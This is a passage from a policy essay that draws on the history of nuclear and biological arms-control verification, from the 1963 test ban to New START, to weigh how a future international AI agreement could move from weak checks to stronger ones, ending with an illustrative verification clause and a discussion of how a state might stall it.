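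In December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Neither three nor seven visits would have achieved much by chance alone. If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 a year. Suppose the Soviet Union had secretly carried out five tests and inspectors had chosen tremors at random:

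three inspections: 1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14 per cent chance of visiting at least one test

seven inspections: 1 − 0.93^5 ≈ 30 per cent

Either quota would have depended on intelligence agencies telling inspectors where to look.

A compromise on five inspections would probably not have saved the wider ban. When the final talks opened on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason, even if it does not plan to cheat.

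The American position also hardened because Air Force analysts overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, which made more inspections seem necessary. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but Burr and Montford write that the American work was so secret that the analysts took several years to find the error.

The treaty the three powers signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side thought its own instruments could detect them well enough. In the preamble, the parties promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. That same month, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of larger underground explosions. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing "a routine event".

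The treaty was hard to strengthen because any amendment needed a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. In 1988, six countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests, but at the amendment conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block the change.

Governments signed a separate ban on all tests in 1996, 33 years after the first treaty. By April 2025 it had 178 ratifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, but it is still not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. Baker describes a network of about 300 sensor stations that states have funded and hosted even though the treaty is not in force. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

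The 1963 treaty was worth having because it ended American, Soviet and British testing in the atmosphere, a serious source of radioactive fallout. But the second step took at least a generation to follow.

### Biological weapons and the missing protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes.

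In 1986, the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The declarations are politically but not legally binding, and nobody is assigned to check them. For decades, fewer than half of the parties submitted one in a typical year.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added legally binding declarations and laboratory visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The convention still has no verification protocol.

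The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying case for AI, because biological laboratories, like data centres, are dual-use sites. It also shows that a scandal does not always produce better checks. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret weapons programme while belonging to the convention. That was at least as serious a failure as Iraq's nuclear programme, which governments discovered at about the same time and answered with much stronger inspections.

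### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The original safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the early 1970s, concentrated on declared nuclear sites. Baker lists the reasons specialists give for this focus. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and considered wider access politically unacceptable. They also lacked good methods for finding hidden plants. These explanations come mostly from expert opinion, with little documentary evidence.

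Iraq hid part of its secret nuclear programme in buildings next to the sites that inspectors visited, and the programme was exposed only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then found that its existing agreements already gave it powers it had not been using, and it started demanding design information earlier and taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material.

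Other powers required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the agency adopted as a template in 1997. Each state has to ratify its own protocol. Baker reports that inspection technologies that the IAEA could introduce by majority vote spread quickly, while changes that needed ratification took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. By 2021, 132 states had both kinds of agreement in force. Many others regard the Additional Protocol as optional, because for about 25 years the treaty had required only the weaker checks.

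The combination of a shock and an existing institution moved the parties. The IAEA had inspectors, a governing board and legal powers that it could interpret more broadly within months. The Biological Weapons Convention had none of these when Yeltsin made his admission. The comparison supports Baker's advice to build an incomplete system early, although laboratories that can grow a weapon from a few cells are also harder to inspect than uranium plants.

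States can drop stronger checks after accepting them. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for several years, then stopped after the United States withdrew from a nuclear deal with it.

### The threshold treaty and the 1988 experiments

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), doubts about verification kept this Threshold Test Ban Treaty out of force until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that both countries had nevertheless observed the limit since 1977.

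The Reagan administration rejected the treaty at first because of those doubts, but began negotiating new verification rules in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. American officials favoured CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried about 30 feet from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the bomb's power. Soviet officials and many American specialists thought earthquake instruments were adequate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists* reported in January 1988.

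Reagan and Gorbachev settled the matter by trying both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment, which they agreed to at their December 1987 summit. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) describes the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. Americans measured the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The US government announced the same day that the experiments had shown its method to be effective and unintrusive, according to another statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

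*Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the comparison made it possible to agree on the verification rules. The treaty took effect in December 1990, three years after the summit. Van der Vink and Paine add that the negotiations changed American views of whether the Soviet Union had been complying.

Two explosions are too few to estimate a method's error rate reliably, but they had practical value. Each side brought its instruments onto the other's most secret test site, saw what they recorded, and found the result acceptable. However, relations were improving quickly and both governments already wanted the treaty, so the experiment may have removed the last obstacle without being the main reason for it.

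### From satellites to inspectors, and back again

The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences. Moscow rejected inspections as a cover for spying, so each side could verify compliance only by national technical means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty introduced on-site inspections in 1987, and START I extended them to long-range missiles in 1991.

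According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the new inspectors watched the Soviet Union eliminate its 654 SS-20 missiles, the last of them by May 1991, and the American and Soviet team leaders signed the report together. This shared work probably made START I easier to accept, since officials had feared that inspectors would steal secrets and could see that they hadn't. The change in Soviet leadership mattered at least as much, because Gorbachev accepted a degree of openness that his predecessors had refused for decades.

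Progress was uneven. In 2002, the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check it once START I's inspections ended. START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect only in February 2011, so for 14 months neither side could inspect the other's long-range weapons.

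New START then expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal was too small to meet China's nuclear build-up. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, when the two sides paused them because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

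The United States had also left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, so none of the three treaties with extensive American and Russian inspections is in force today. Trained inspectors and decades of shared routine could not preserve the agreements once the two governments stopped wanting them.

### How much the record can show

| Agreement | Early checks | What followed | Time taken |
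|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Each side's own instruments | Parties never extended it underground; a wider ban is still not in force | 33 years to signature of the wider ban |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None, then yearly declarations from the late 1980s | Talks on a protocol failed in 2001 | No verification after 54 years |
| Nuclear safeguards, early 1970s | Inspections of declared sites | Additional Protocol from 1997 | About 25 years |
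| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Each side's own instruments | New rules with on-site measurement | 16 years |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites and other national means | New treaties with inspections in 1987 and 1991 | 15 to 19 years |
| New START, in force 2011 | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2026 | 15 years |

Of the five agreements that started with weak checks, three led to stronger checks. For SALT I, governments negotiated new treaties instead of improving the old one, so a strict count would include only two. The fastest move to stronger checks took 15 years, and the example site could complete about 180 runs above the threshold in that time.

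Five cases cannot support a forecast. Even if they were independent and typical, three successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 85 per cent. The cases are neither independent nor typical. Four of them concern nuclear weapons, and because historians write about treaties that mattered, the list leaves out modest agreements that faded and negotiations that failed because one side demanded strong checks at the start.

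The successes also came close together. The INF Treaty, the joint experiments, START I and most of the work on stronger safeguards date from 1987 to 1997, around the end of the Cold War, and that unusual change in world politics may explain most of the good results. Better relations were not enough on their own, though, since the biological weapons negotiators had the same favourable years and still failed.

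These cases give little support to the idea that an AI agreement will strengthen on its own, or to the claim that weak checks always become permanent. In the cases that succeeded, the parties had a working institution or a disputed method they could test together, and leaders who wanted the result.

### Why a first stage tends to stay

A first agreement can reduce pressure for a stronger one by removing the harm that people were campaigning against. Public campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests grew because fallout had contaminated fishermen and rain. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, which frightened people less, so governments could continue them under less pressure. An AI agreement could have the same effect if it reduced visible accidents but did not restrict secret training. The INF Treaty was different because thousands of long-range missiles remained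 a visible threat after the SS-20s were gone.

Every upgrade also needs consent again. To get from the first of the four verification stages to the last, the example agreement would need three upgrades. If each government had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing each time:

both agree to one upgrade: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent

both agree to all three: 0.64^3 ≈ 26 per cent

A government that has agreed once may be more likely to agree again, which would raise the second figure. The calculation still explains why the IAEA could use its existing powers quickly while the Additional Protocol spread slowly.

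A party that benefits from weak checks can block stronger ones if they require its consent. In 1991, the United States did not want to stop underground testing, and Article II of the 1963 treaty allowed it to block a ban. Even a party that isn't cheating may want to protect a lead, a military programme that the agreement permits, or, like Khrushchev, the secret that it is behind.

Organisations also build programmes around what the first agreement allows. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the weapons laboratories then had those programmes to defend.

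Verifiers can become attached to old routines too. Negotiators of New START no longer needed the missile-flight data that the two sides had exchanged under START I. According to the chief American negotiator, whom Baker cites, some senators insisted on keeping the exchange because they remembered it as a success. The same attachment could keep AI inspectors counting chips long after other work would be a better use of their time.

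### Deadlines, expiry and technical triggers

Negotiators can set a date for the next stage in the agreement. A date is easy to understand, and officials who miss it have to explain why. But setting a date has no effect on engineering, and estimates for when secure chips will be ready have already slipped. If the date arrives before the technology, the parties must either install something unreliable or ignore their own deadline, which makes the next deadline less credible.

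A technical trigger ties the next stage to a test result. For instance, the parties might have to install network taps once the taps had passed an agreed trial. The weak point is deciding whether the taps have passed. A government that dislikes taps can dispute the result or, if it controls the trial site, prevent the trial from producing one.

An agreement that expires unless it is upgraded puts more pressure on the parties. Suppose a government values the weak agreement at 5 points, a stronger one at 3 and no agreement at 0. If the weak agreement has no expiry date, the government will stall, because 5 is more than 3. If the weak agreement is about to expire, the government will accept the upgrade, because 3 is more than 0. But if it values the stronger agreement at −1, it will let the weak one lapse, and both sides will lose the early checks.

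The United States and Britain tried something like this in 1958, when they offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year and to continue year by year, provided that an inspection system was working and other arms-control talks made progress. The parties never installed the system. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer bound, but it did not test again until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. For almost two years, neither side wanted to be the first to resume.

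New START shows the opposite danger. Its text allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties used it in 2021. When that extension ran out, relations were too poor for a new treaty. An expiry clause works best when governments would probably have strengthened the agreement anyway, and it does the most damage during a crisis, when inspections are most useful.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better precedent. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and as part of the bargain they set a 1996 target for finishing a comprehensive test ban, which negotiators met. The treaty was never likely to disappear, so states without nuclear weapons could use the decision as leverage at fairly low risk, but only once.

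### Delegated powers, trials and wider permissions

Delegation reduces how often legislatures have to consent. The original text can list methods that officials may add later, as the IAEA's agreements did in effect with environmental sampling. States can also volunteer more than their agreements require. Krawec describes a scheme under which some states send the IAEA extra trade data, or report monthly or quarterly instead of annually. This requires no new treaty, but a state can stop volunteering at any time.

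Flexible powers can strengthen a system, but they can also weaken it, as some negotiators of the first safeguards agreements feared. A rule that let officials add checks but required a new agreement to remove one would reduce this risk. It would also preserve useless checks, such as the exchange of missile-flight data.

With only two parties, there is no majority to outvote an objector. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, either leading power can veto a new method. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that a method takes effect unless both sides object. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in disputes this way. But in 2019 its appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a default rule also needs a way to keep vacancies from halting the process.

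Joint trials have the best evidence behind them. The trials of 1987 and 1988 took nine months from the summit to the second explosion, and they could have caught an error like the American overestimate of Soviet earthquakes. A trial also gives both governments experience with the mutually trusted research that Shih and colleagues want. But it does not bind anyone to use the results, and a government can always ask for another trial.

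The most promising remedy is to make what a state may do depend on the checks it accepts. The MIRI draft does this strictly, requiring data centres that cannot be verified to stay switched off. The IAEA does it more mildly. It can reduce routine inspections at a state's declared sites once it concludes that the state, if it has an Additional Protocol, has no undeclared nuclear material. In both cases a government that delays bears the consequences itself, whereas under an expiry clause both sides do.

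The example agreement does not forbid any training, so it has few permissions to widen. But it does require notice, and the notice period can depend on the checks at the site.

### An advancement clause for the example

The following clause combines joint trials, a technical trigger, a reversed default and conditions that ease as checks improve. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Within 90 days of this agreement's entry into force, the parties shall begin joint trials of network taps and recomputation at one declared site in each country. The trials shall end within 18 months.
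2. A method passes if it detects at least 90 per cent of hidden test workloads, each equivalent to spreading 10^26 FLOP over a year at a declared site, and reveals only whether a site has undeclared work. It must also produce no more than one false accusation per site in 100 years.
3. Two experts from each party and a neutral chair shall judge the trials within 60 days, by majority vote and only on evidence that all of them can examine. The parties shall name the chair and two substitutes before ratification. An absence shall not prevent a vote.
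4. Each party shall install a method that passes at all its declared sites within 12 months, without further ratification, unless both parties object.
5. Until a site has an approved method, its owner shall give 90 days' notice of each run above 10^26 FLOP and admit inspectors every month. Afterwards, 10 days' notice and four visits a year are enough.
6. If a party is more than six months late with installation, the other may switch off the same method at its own sites. After another six months, it may also stop giving notice of training runs. Data exchange and visits shall continue for at least two years after that.

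The 90 per cent standard follows the IAEA, which aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. To be 95 per cent confident that a method reaches that standard, the experts would need to see it catch 29 hidden workloads in a row, since 0.9^29 is about 5 per cent. They could not observe 100 years of operation, so they would have to estimate the false-alarm rate from many short samples of honest operation.

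If everything went to plan, the new method would be working about 35 months after the agreement began. That is close to the three years between the 1987 summit and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's entry into force, but it may be too little time for technology that still has unsolved problems. If no method passed the trials, the parties would keep the long notice and monthly visits and could agree to a second round.

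Paragraph 4 is likely to be the hardest to ratify because legislators would be approving equipment that nobody had finished designing. They might accept it more readily because the clause names only two methods and forbids both from revealing anything beyond the agreed answer.

### How a party could stall, and what the other could do

One of the two states might sign the agreement and then decide it does not want taps. It could offer a trial site with old chips and an unusual network, where success would prove little about its main site. The rival can best protect itself by choosing the trial site from the declared list, and the negotiators should add that right to paragraph 1.

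The reluctant state might next claim that secret research shows the taps leak military data. It could sincerely believe this and be wrong, as the United States was about its earthquake figures. Under paragraph 3, the experts would ignore the claim unless they could all see the evidence. If the reluctant state then withdrew its two experts, the other three could still vote, but the state's officials would call the result one-sided.

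It could also demand a stricter test, perhaps one that catches runs a tenth as large. Some engineers would agree, because better algorithms may make smaller runs dangerous. Daley expects each such demand to prompt others. The clause allows a stricter standard for the next method but no changes to the test under way.

Once a method had passed, the reluctant state could stall most easily by delaying access to its site without openly refusing it. Customs officers could hold the taps for inspection, technicians could wait months for visas, and the site could close its network rooms for repairs. The 12-month limit ends in month 35 and the grace period in month 41, so the rival would have to wait almost three and a half years before it could switch off the taps at its own sites. By then, the reluctant state's site could have completed about 40 undeclared runs.

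Negotiators could shorten this by having the taps installed during the trials, sealed and switched off, so that little work would remain after a successful vote. They could also have both sides install them at the same pace, one building at a time, so that neither got far ahead.

Outside the clause, the rival could publish the experts' findings, use more satellites and informants to watch the reluctant state, delay chip exports or speed up its own AI programme. Each option has a drawback. For example, public accusations may make it harder for leaders to back down, and a faster programme may start the race the agreement was meant to slow.

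The 90-day notice and monthly visits would bother a government that wants to train openly and only dislikes taps. A government that was cheating would not declare its secret runs, so the longer notice would not delay them. If it expected a secret run to give it a decisive lead, no penalty in paragraph 6 would do much to deter it.

The rival would still learn something from the missed dates. Under this clause, it would know by month 41 at the latest that the other state was refusing a check that had passed a fair test. The 1963 treaty's promise to keep negotiating had no date, and for decades nobody could say when a party had broken it. The rival should not take the refusal as proof of a secret lead, though. Khrushchev refused inspectors partly to hide Soviet weakness, and a rival that misread his refusal this way would have prepared for the wrong danger.
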